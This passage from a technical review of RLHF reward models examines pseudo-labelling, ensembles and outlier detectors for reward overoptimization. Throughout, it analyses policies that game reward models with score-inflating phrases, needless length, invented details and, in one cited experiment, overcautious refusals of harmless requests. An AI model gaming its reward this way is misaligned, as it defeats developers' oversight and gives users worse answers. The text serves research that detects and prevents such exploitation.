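If the reward model assigns the pseudo-labels itself, they contain its own errors. When it scores one response $\Delta$ points above another and training treats that ranking as correct, the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which training can lower only by increasing $\Delta$. For example, suppose the reward model ranks 62% of pairs correctly when the gap is 0.5 points, which matches its confidence of 0.62. If retraining increases the gap on those pairs to 2 points, its confidence rises to 0.88 but the rankings stay the same, so a well-calibrated reward model becomes overconfident without becoming more accurate.

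The straight-line example shows the worst case. Once the policy's responses lie between 1 and 2, the reward model ranks every pair wrongly, so its pseudo-labels are all wrong, and retraining on them keeps the slope positive.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous conference submission, gives a general version of the objection, based on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Human preferences $H$ shape the labelled dataset $D$, the dataset shapes the reward model, and the reward model produces the pseudo-labels $L$. Each step can lose information about $H$ but cannot add any:

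$$I(H;L)\;\le\;I(H;D).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Sampling responses from the policy does not help, because they contain no new human judgments. The only other source of information is the pretrained network used to initialize the reward model.

### Spreading out the scores

*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids pseudo-labels. As PPO training progressed, Dou, Liu and colleagues first drew two responses from the policy for each of 1,000 prompts and computed the difference between the reward model's scores for them. The variance of these differences fell during training, which they took as a sign that the reward model was losing its ability to tell responses apart. But the variance would also fall if the policy's responses became more alike, and the measurement used no human or gold labels that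 could distinguish between the two explanations.

Each training step of the method works as follows:

1. Take a batch of human-labelled pairs from the original dataset, and a batch of prompts with $k$ responses $s_1,\dots,s_k$ each from the current policy.
2. Measure how far apart the reward model's scores for the unlabelled responses are:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i)-r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big).$$

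3. Move the parameters a small, temporary step in the direction that increases this spread, to $\theta'=\theta+\eta\nabla J(\theta)$.
4. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss on the labelled pairs at $\theta'$, and use it to update the original parameters $\theta$.

To first order, the loss at $\theta'$ is $\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla J$. The second term is lowest where spreading the scores also lowers the loss on the labelled pairs. This is meant to make the reward model rely more on features that still vary among the policy's responses and also predict human choices. However, $J$ depends only on the absolute difference between two scores, so it is just as high when the worse response gets the higher score, and everything the reward model learns about quality still comes from the old labelled pairs.

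Dou and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. In each round they retrained the reward model with samples from the latest policy and then ran PPO again. The table gives the percentage of 100 prompts on which human evaluators preferred the new policy to the starting policy, with ties counted separately.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 54 |
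| 2 | 63 | 65 | 57 |
| 3 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| 4 | 68 | 65 | 77 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 |

The win rate in each column falls in that column's last round. With 100 prompts, drops of 4 to 8 points could be due to chance, although the win rates judged by GPT-4 on the same tasks fell too. On the dialogue data, the reward model's score kept rising in the fourth round while the win rates fell, so overoptimization seems to have returned.

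The best round of MetaRM clearly beat ordinary PPO. On helpfulness, human evaluators preferred it on 67 prompts and PPO on 5. But the researchers chose the best round after seeing the results, and they seem to have compared three or four rounds of training with a single PPO run. Extra rounds alone can help, as Ackermann and colleagues found when they moved the KL reference and left the reward model unchanged. A fairer baseline would have used the same number of rounds and retrained the reward model in the usual way.

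### Letting the policy's samples vote

Reward learning on policy (RLP) was one of the baselines in the reweighting experiments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first train a reward model and a policy in the standard way. They then sample ten responses from the policy for each unlabelled instruction and retrain the reward model on these responses together with the original preference pairs. Finally, they train a new policy against the retrained reward model, beginning again from the starting policy.

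One variant, RLP-UML, changes how the reward model represents responses. It treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same thing, with internal representations $z_1$ and $z_2$, and adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_M=\mathbb{E}\big[-I(z_1;z_2)+D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(z\mid v_1)\,\|\,p(z\mid v_2)\big)\big].$$

The first part favours representations that share information. The second, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, penalises whatever differs between the two views $v_1$ and $v_2$. This should remove superficial detail, but it could also remove information about differences in quality, which a reward model needs to tell two responses to the same prompt apart.

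The other variant, RLP-SPG, creates pseudo-labels. A smaller language model sorts the ten responses into groups with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of them, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response, and a random response from the other groups becomes the rejected one. This assumes that the most common answer is probably right. The largest group held 60% of the responses to a request to explain why the sky is blue, which was enough for a pseudo-label, but only 20% of the responses to a question about which fruit to add to a fruit salad. The pseudo-labels therefore mostly cover prompts with a fairly definite answer.

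Lang and colleagues ran their experiments in AlpacaFarm with 10,000 labelled pairs, 20,000 unlabelled instructions and 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They also compared several ways of making the pseudo-labels. In the table below, the second column shows how often the pseudo-labels matched AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator, and the third shows the trained policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions.

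| Source of pseudo-labels | Label accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | – | 46.8% |
| The policy compares two random samples | 52% | 46.0% |
| The reward model compares two random samples | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group against the rest, all prompts | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group against the rest, confident prompts only (RLP-SPG) | 59% | 50.2% |

The 56% in the third row is a rare measurement of a preference-trained reward model's pairwise accuracy on responses from the policy trained against it. This is only slightly better than guessing, but without the matching figure for the starting policy's responses, it does not show that accuracy declined.

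RLP-SPG also had a higher win rate than PPO in a human evaluation (57.4% vs. 55.1%), and RLP-UML came between them in both comparisons. These gains are small given that a win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the PPO figures come from the earlier AlpacaFarm paper. The pseudo-labels may also have encouraged longer answers, because the preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. PPO had already more than doubled the length of the policy's answers.

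Some versions did worse than ordinary PPO. Using labels from the policy itself lowered the win rate slightly, and replacing RLP-UML's extra loss with one that kept as much information about each response as possible lowered it to 44.4%. In Ackermann and colleagues' own implementation, RLP-SPG did worse than PPO in three of four settings. On summaries, RLP-SPG used 200,000 sampled responses and PPO used 300,000, which may explain part of the gap. But two rounds of the same paper's reweighting method also used 200,000 samples and beat PPO.

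### Labelling only the best and the worst

A reward model makes fewer mistakes on pairs that are far apart in quality. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, use this to get more accurate pseudo-labels:

1. Train a "teacher" preference model on the labelled pairs. It reads two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer.
2. For each unlabelled prompt, have the policy write $N$ responses, usually 64, and run a tournament between them to find the best and the worst.
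3. Add the best and worst as a new pair, with the best as the preferred response. Optionally, discard pairs about which the teacher is unsure.
4. Train the reward model on equal numbers of human-labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs.

The table shows results for an 11-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries. Accuracy is measured on held-out human comparisons. The win rate is how often the reward model's choice among 64 summaries beat an ordinary summary from the starting policy, according to a separate model trained on the held-out comparisons.

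| Training data | Accuracy | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pseudo-labels on random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best response against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best response against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-labelling made the reward model slightly less accurate, as the circularity objection implies. Using only the highest- and lowest-scored samples helped about as much as, or more than, adding the other half of the human labels. Pace and colleagues suggest this is because the human-labelled summaries came from other models, and the policy was much less likely to produce them.

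By their theorem, if the teacher's predicted probabilities are never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the pseudo-labels are correct with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$ as $N$ grows. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at least 80%. But the condition has to hold for every pair, including pairs with responses that the teacher badly overrates, and overoptimization depends on those responses.

Even correct pseudo-labels can reinforce an exploit. In the earlier example, one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds ten points to its score and nothing to its quality. The phrase appears in about 6% of sets of 64 responses, and a response that contains it always scores highest. The pseudo-label is still right about 94% of the time in these sets, because a response of ordinary quality is usually better than the lowest-scoring one, even though the scores contain errors. Over all prompts, more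 than 99% of the labels are correct. Yet the phrase appears in 6% of the preferred responses and almost none of the rejected ones, so retraining on these pairs reinforces the phrase's effect on the score. In human-labelled pairs, the phrase would appear equally often in preferred and rejected responses. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of such exploitation up to $N=64$.

Most of the experiments used samples from the starting policy, so they did not test whether the method still works as the policy changes. Others repeated the method after reinforcement learning, using responses from the newly trained policy. Each repetition improved the reward model's best-of-n choices but reduced its accuracy gains on the human pairs.

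### Reading the policy's hidden states

R2M gives the reward model something besides text. A language model's hidden states are the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, and they change as training changes the policy. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found that responses with similar hidden states tended to have similar scores and the same preference label. (Hidden states can also warn that a score is unreliable, which is a separate use.) Each step of R2M has four parts:

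1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the system saves the hidden states from its last layer.
2. The reward model reads each response as usual, while a small added module extracts information from the hidden states. The score combines both, with the hidden states gaining weight as training goes on.
3. The policy updates on these scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group become a pseudo-labelled pair. The reward model trains on these pairs, but only the added module and the output layer change.

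The training loss also includes a term that separates the scores within a group. The term first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so scores of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 have the same effect on it as scores of 1, 0 and −1. Huang and colleagues argue that the term amplifies only real differences in quality, but if the responses are equally good and the small differences are errors, it amplifies the errors.

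The table compares R2M with other ways of treating the reward model. Chat results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and summarization results are win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each cell gives the result with GRPO, then with RLOO, a similar algorithm.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% / 28.4% | 75.2% / 75.3% |
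| Trained further on labelled pairs before the run | 31.5% / 30.5% | 66.3% / 67.3% |
| Output layer updated on its own labels, no hidden states | 32.0% / 31.0% | 67.0% / 66.9% |
| R2M | 35.6% / 34.5% | 81.0% / 81.6% |

Self-labelled updates without hidden states improved chat results slightly but lowered summary results by about 8 points. Further training on properly labelled pairs lowered summary results almost as much, so the pseudo-labels may not have been the cause. R2M did best on both tasks. When random noise replaced its hidden states, its chat result under RLOO fell to 25.4%, below that of the frozen reward model, so the hidden states must have contributed something useful.

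That contribution may be consistent with the data-processing inequality. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human preferences, so its hidden states may carry preference information that the reward model's dataset lacked. The summarisation policy is harder to explain this way, although it had also learned from human-written summaries.

### Updates that bring in outside information

Other methods also update the reward during training but get their corrections from a stronger model, an answer key or a separate check. The circularity objection does not apply to these methods in the same way, because the corrections can contradict the reward model's scores. For example, Asghari and colleagues used a much larger model in place of human labellers, so its labels could correct the smaller reward model's mistakes.

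In *Cooper*, the new information comes from the reference answers. Hong and colleagues found that their answer-checking program accepted only 63% of correct answers, because it often failed to recognise unusual formats, but about 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. They therefore used it to pick correct answers from the policy's samples. They also used it to confirm that the assistant model's altered versions were wrong, but its rejections are less reliable. On their benchmark, only 72% of the answers it rejected were actually wrong, although the share should be higher for answers that a model has deliberately made wrong.

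The updated reward model avoided the collapse that occurred with a fixed one, but it barely beat using the program's verdict directly as the reward. The Qwen policy averaged 58.0% with the updated reward model and 57.5% with the program's verdict, and the Llama policy averaged 42.7% and 42.2%. Most of the benefit on such tasks is therefore available without a learned reward model. The approach would be more valuable where a program can check only some of the answers.

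Baldo and colleagues, whose retrained counselling reward model failed in a new way, also developed Dynalize, a method that changes the reward during training. A separate language model reads the policy's recent responses, mainly those that the updates are reinforcing, and describes any suspicious habits. A judge checks later responses for these habits, and the system lowers the reward for responses that show them. The system removes a penalty once the policy stops triggering it. Dynalize can stop an exploit that the reward model scores highly, but it will miss any habit that the separate model also considers good.

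*CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generators, argues that the main problem is a lack of supervision in the regions that optimization creates, rather than the reward model's inaccuracy itself. Its method continually refits the reward model on the generator's current samples. Refitting also requires a source of labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, cites the URPO method as evidence that self-generated rewards often fail without human preference data. The survey favours training the evaluator specifically against the policy's exploits.

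All these methods aim to make the reward model more accurate on the current policy's responses, but the studies with accuracy figures measured something else:

| Study and method | Where the researchers measured accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues, MetaRM | Held-out pairs from the original data | About the same as ordinary training |
| Lang and colleagues, RLP | Policy samples, but only for the pseudo-labels | 52–59% |
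| Pace and colleagues, West-of-N | Held-out human pairs | Up 1.6 points on summaries |
| Huang and colleagues, R2M | UltraFeedback test pairs | Up from 72.3% to 77.4% and 78.6% |
| Hong and colleagues, *Cooper* | A fixed maths benchmark | Almost unchanged |

Their win rates and test scores show whether the final policy improved, but not whether it improved because the reward model ranked its responses more accurately.

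### How labels without new information can help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses the circularity argument to set up a puzzle. It proves that training a reward model and optimizing a policy against it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly to the labelled pairs, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and optimization is exact. Under these conditions, online training should therefore have no advantage.

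In practice it does. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, first with offline DPO on human preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human pairs scored them. DPO then trained the policy on the best and worst summaries. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

| Policy | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
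|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the starting policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training added 4.5 to 9.6 points without any new human labels. Longer training does not explain the gain, since a second pass of offline DPO brought the smaller model only to 52.2%. The number of samples does not explain it either, since nearly tripling the prompts for online DPO added at most half a point.

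The paper's explanation is that recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one. A neural network can learn a simpler function from fewer examples, so the human labels are enough to train a fairly good reward model but not an equally good policy directly. Optimizing against the reward model then narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. Consistent with this, reward models with 1.4 billion parameters chose among summaries about as well as ones with 6.9 billion, but a larger policy wrote better summaries.

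The researchers also tested two tasks on which recognising a good answer should be no easier than producing one. With two-word summaries, online DPO won 23.2% of comparisons and offline DPO 21.9%. When the true reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, online DPO did no better than offline DPO. Another possible explanation for the second result is that a reward model without access to the reference is too inaccurate to help.

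A policy can learn from a reward model's labels because producing good responses is harder than judging them. This does not explain how a reward model could learn from its own labels, since the model producing the labels and the model learning from them then have the same job. Any improvement has to come from making better use of information already in the dataset or the pretrained network. The data-processing inequality allows this because it only limits how much information the pseudo-labels can contain, and ordinary training may not have used all the information available.

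A reward model can correct errors left by its original training if a better model, the teacher, labels new samples for it. In the straight-line example, human labels between 0 and 1 are enough to fit a quadratic reward model that ranks every pair between 1 and 2 correctly. If the quadratic model labels those pairs, a straight line fitted to them gets the correct negative slope without any new human labels. West-of-N may work partly in this way. On summaries, its teacher could compare two responses side by side and was 72.5% accurate, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels was 70.9% accurate. Training with West-of-N raised the ordinary model's accuracy to 72.5%, the same as the teacher's.

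Reward models can also correct noise in the original labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report from the group behind MetaRM, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons of responses from Anthropic's assistants. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average preferred the response that the labeller had rejected. In a held-out set, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the models most strongly preferred the labeller's choice, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly preferred the rejected response. A reward model trained only on the training pairs where the ten models most strongly disagreed with the label did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels improved it.

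This works when the mistakes in the labels are scattered, because the models learn the general pattern and can then identify the exceptions. It fails when labellers share a bias, or when all ten models learn the same shortcut, such as a preference for long answers. The models then agree on the wrong answers, so their mistakes look like the most reliable labels in the dataset.

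## Can a training run detect an unreliable reward model without labels?

A training run may be unable to repair its reward model without new information, but it might still show when the scores have become unreliable, so that developers can stop the run or pay for labels. With little compute, developers can measure how far the policy has moved, how unusual its responses look, or how much several reward models disagree about them, though none of these is a direct measure of accuracy.

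### Distance from the starting policy

Most runs record the KL divergence. The simplest estimate, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over sampled responses, is noisy and can be negative. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the average of $\tfrac12\big(\log(\pi/\pi_0)\big)^2$. This approximates the divergence well only while the two policies are similar. If every sampled response has become $e^{30}$ times as likely, the divergence is 30 nats, but the formula applied to whole responses gives 450. KL figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

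Even an exact divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, not whether the reward model is wrong about its new responses. Suppose training teaches a policy to begin every response with a phrase that the starting policy used once in ten trillion responses, and changes nothing else. The divergence is about 30 nats. If the phrase adds the same amount to every score, the reward model ranks every pair as before and loses no accuracy. Accuracy can also fall while the divergence stays small. As shown earlier, a policy can write 10% of its responses in a style that was 22,000 times rarer under the starting policy and still stay within 1 nat of it.

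Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) come close to measuring a reward model's accuracy at a large divergence in *Helping or Herding?*, though no experiment here measures it. They trained policies far from their starting points against groups of five reward models, each built on a separately pretrained network, and used a larger reward model to score the outputs. At similarly high divergence, the scores visibly fell only when the five reward models were the smallest size, 220 million parameters. However, the scoring model had been trained on the same preference data as the five. Ratings from PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on that data, showed more decline at high divergence.

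### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues adapted a detector from image classification that needs only the reward model's scores for the two responses in a pair:

$$S=-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

A higher $S$ is supposed to mean a less familiar pair. A pair with scores of 2 and 1 has an $S$ of −2.3, and a pair with scores of 0 and −1 has an $S$ of −0.3. A developer can use the detector without seeing the reward model's internal layers or training data.

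Its AUROC on the translated summaries described earlier was 72.8% for translated responses, 63.1% for translated prompts and 77.1% when both were translated. An AUROC of 72.8% means that a pair with translated responses got a higher $S$ than an English pair 72.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is too weak for filtering individual responses during training. If $S$ is roughly normal with the same spread in both groups, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary pairs catches about 22% of pairs with translated responses and 12% of those with translated prompts. If one pair in ten had unfamiliar responses, about two-thirds of the flagged pairs would be ordinary. Batch averages are far more sensitive. The AUROC for translated responses corresponds to a difference of 0.86 standard deviations between the group means, which would be unmistakable in a batch of 1,000 pairs.

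But an average of $S$ has a more basic problem in training, because optimization raises scores and higher scores lower $S$. Translation, by contrast, can raise $S$ only by lowering scores. High outputs from a classifier suggest that an image resembles the training examples of some class, whereas high outputs from a reward model are supposed to mean that a response is good. By this formula, a response with a hugely inflated score looks more familiar than anything in the training data. Adding five points to every score would also lower $S$ by five without changing any rankings. LeVine and colleagues did not test the detector on an optimized policy.

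### Disagreement among reward models

Reward models trained on the same labels can agree on familiar responses and still extrapolate differently, so their disagreement may show where the labels say little. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies from the same pretrained network on the same pairs, changing only the random seed, which set the initial output layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The choice matters when one member overrates a response:

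| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The mean favours A because of a single extreme score, while the other two methods favour B.

The main experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy, and up to about 75% higher with a quarter of the labels reversed. The plain mean led to overoptimization with the reversed labels. In PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty both reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. With a single proxy, the KL penalty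 had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

When PPO optimized the mean, the variance among the five scores nearly tripled during training with clean labels and rose about 2.5 times with the partly reversed ones. It started much higher with the partly reversed labels, so a developer should compare the variance with its own starting value instead of a fixed threshold. With the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20% on the partly reversed labels. But once training penalizes disagreement, low variance is no longer independent evidence that the scores are sound. The policy may be staying with responses that the proxies judge well, or it may have found errors that all five share. Coste and colleagues could tell the difference because they had a gold reward model.

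Eisenstein and colleagues tracked rankings instead of variance. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five responses to each validation prompt and computed the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. Agreement fell during training, most under a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining. This resembles the checkpoint test of accuracy, with a second reward model in place of the gold standard, and it has the same confounder, since agreement also falls when the responses become closer in quality. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, halving the spread of quality cuts the correlation between two reward models from 0.64 to 0.31, although their errors have not grown. The variance of their scores for a given response would not change, so it is useful to record both variance and correlation.

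Disagreement between two reward models limits their average accuracy. If they rank a pair in opposite orders, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. But low disagreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two reward models can agree on every pair and be wrong about all of them.

### When every member makes the same mistake

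To see how much variety an ensemble needs, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 networks from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each network five times to produce 25 reward models per size. These models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. At the smallest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining picked different best responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may have been between nearly equal responses.

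Varying the pretraining helped. On summaries, policies using the largest reward models beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90% with five that did not, as judged by a still larger one. But certain habits grew under the most varied ensembles too:

- Lists appeared in about 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data, but in roughly half of the trained policy's responses.
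- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they copied from the post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

All five ensemble members rewarded these habits, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

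The straight-line example shows why misspecification is especially hard to detect from disagreement between reward models. Suppose five straight-line reward models each learn from a separate sample of labels between 0 and 1. Their slopes are all close to 1. On responses between 1 and 2, they disagree about score differences no more than they did between 0 and 1, yet they rank every pair wrongly. Five quadratic models trained on the same samples would disagree far more between 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1, with about 30 times the variance, even if they had enough labels to all rank the pairs correctly. Disagreement reflects a shortage of labels, but it may not reveal a mistake that every model of the same form must make.

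Adding members to an ensemble does not solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the members' average reward. If that average is biased, the policy inherits the bias.

Better uncertainty estimates have a similar limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of each score's error range from errors on held-out labelled examples. These examples come from the training distribution, and the paper acknowledges that the ranges may become unreliable if the policy's outputs shift severely. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, proposes a direct test of such ranges. It calls a ranking confident if the two responses' ranges do not overlap. Scores of 2.0 ± 0.4 and 1.0 ± 0.4 would give a confident ranking,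 while 2.0 ± 0.6 and 1.0 ± 0.6 would not. The test then measures the share of all pairs whose ranking is both confident and wrong, which requires labels.

### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers before producing a score, and exploits may stand out in that list. (R2M, described earlier, uses the policy's internal numbers instead.) Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into 128 or 256 numbers. Its training objective penalises information that does not help to predict preferences. The detector then works as follows:

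1. Compute the compressed representations of many responses from the starting policy, and estimate their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
2. For each new response with representation $s$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

3. Flag the response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the starting policy's responses.
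4. Track the share of flagged responses during training.

The Mahalanobis distance measures each direction relative to its usual variation. A change of 1 is ten standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but only a tenth of one where it is 10. If the representations are normally distributed with 128 dimensions, the squared distance $D^2$ averages 128 for ordinary responses and the 1% threshold is about 168. Miao and colleagues first remove extreme responses to make the distribution closer to normal, so the false alarm rate could be above 1%. A developer can check the rate on starting-policy responses left out of the estimate.

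In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, exploitative responses were consistently outliers, while most of the trained policies' other responses stayed close to the starting policy's. The share of responses flagged as outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. For runs that used an ordinary reward model, stopping at that point gave a better policy than using a KL penalty.

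Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of $D$ from the InfoRM reward. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 compared the resulting Llama 2 policy with one trained using an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. It preferred the InfoRM policy in 66.3% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 9.6%. Most of that advantage came from InfoRM itself, because the policy trained with the $D$ penalty won only 28.2% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 24.2%. The penalty helped more on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some exploitation. There, the policy trained with the penalty won 39.2% and lost 16.3%.

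The detector depends on this particular reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to exploits. The experiment also defined exploits narrowly. GPT-4 labelled a response as exploitative if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of caution or strayed far from the question. These failures are easy to notice, and the experiment did not test whether a fluent, relevant but false answer would also appear as an outlier.

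### Penalties for unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* measures familiarity by how well a small network can predict the reward model's internal features. The researchers take the features $T(x,y)$ from one layer of the frozen reward model and train a second network, $P$, to reproduce them on typical responses from the policy. The prediction error should be low on similar responses and higher on unusual ones, so they subtract it from the score:

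$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

Reinforcement learning researchers often reward this kind of error to encourage exploration. Here it counts against a response.

They tested the method only with best-of-n sampling, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and an OpenAssistant reward model. The second network learned only from answers to school maths problems. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer from 512 candidates.

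| Test problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

With fewer candidates, the reward model alone had reached 79.3%, 11.5% and 17.3% on the three tests, so the penalty prevented a real decline. The penalty alone does not measure quality, yet it came within a point of the combined method on school maths and beat it on the other two tests. Much of the benefit seems to come from choosing typical responses, whether or not the reward model misjudged the unusual ones.

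Format probably explains part of this. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The correct answer gave the final number in the required format, and the wrong one didn't. A wrong answer in the right format might still have ranked high after the penalty.

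The second network also has to be imperfect. Larger versions reproduced the features more closely, but accuracy with 512 candidates was 78–80%, compared with 81–82% for smaller versions, apparently because the larger ones could predict unusual responses too. During reinforcement learning, a policy could adapt to the penalty by learning responses that are predictable and overrated. Best-of-n cannot test for this because it doesn't change the policy.

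### Unfamiliar responses and wrong scores

All these signals depend only on the prompts, the responses and the models, not on what people prefer. Imagine two groups of people who agree about every labelled pair but have opposite preferences about the policy's new responses. Every signal would have the same value for both groups, while the reward model's accuracy might be 90% for one and 10% for the other. A label-free signal can therefore indicate accuracy only with an added assumption, usually that unfamiliar responses get worse scores. That assumption can fail in both directions:

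| Signal | Possible false alarm | Possible missed error |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | A harmless phrase opens every response | A few responses are badly overrated |
| Energy score | Both responses score low, but in the right order | An exploit gets a very high score |
| Ensemble disagreement | The members' average is right, but they vary | All members reward needless length |
| Latent outliers | The policy learns a better style of answer | The starting policy already used the exploit |
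| Prediction error | A correct answer has an unusual layout | A wrong answer has the usual layout |

The missed errors in the fourth row may be common. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, both starting policies already invented details in most of their answers about things that do not exist, and the Qwen proxy rewarded this. A detector fitted to those answers would probably treat invented details as normal and might flag an admission of uncertainty.

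A sudden change in any of these signals is still a good reason to inspect the policy's responses. But a steady signal is weak evidence that the reward model is accurate.

### Labelling 200 pairs at intervals

The least costly direct check is a small version of the checkpoint test described earlier, in which people label 200 random pairs from the current policy at regular intervals. If the reward model agrees with a share $a$ of $m$ labels, the 95% margin of error is approximately

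$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}.$$

For 75% accuracy and 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/200}=0.06$, or 6 percentage points either way. Fifty pairs would give a margin of 12 points, and 800 would give 3. Ten checks of 200 pairs take 2,000 judgments, a small fraction of a typical preference dataset.

Comparing two checks is less precise because both contain sampling error. If accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, two samples of 200 pairs would show a statistically significant drop only about 59% of the time. Measuring the starting accuracy once on 2,000 pairs raises this to about 81%. The original dataset may already contain enough held-out pairs from the starting policy, in which case the larger baseline requires no new labels.

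Noisy labels make a drop in accuracy look smaller. If each labeller matches the majority view 85% of the time, a 10-point drop in accuracy against that view looks like a 7-point drop, and detecting it takes about twice as many pairs. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a decline, ten independent checks have a 22% chance of producing at least one false alarm. After a first alarm, a developer could label several hundred more pairs before stopping the run. If a second labeller also labelled some of them, the developer could see whether people agree less often than before, which would suggest that the pairs have become harder.

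Signals that need no labels can help developers decide when to run an extra check, but the pairs used to estimate accuracy should still be chosen at random. If developers label only the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees, they will never find the errors that its members share. The same 200 labels can also test the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. If 10 of the 200 rankings are both confident and wrong, the rate of confident errors is 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A rise in that rate from one check to the next would mean that the reward model is making more errors that disagreement cannot reveal.
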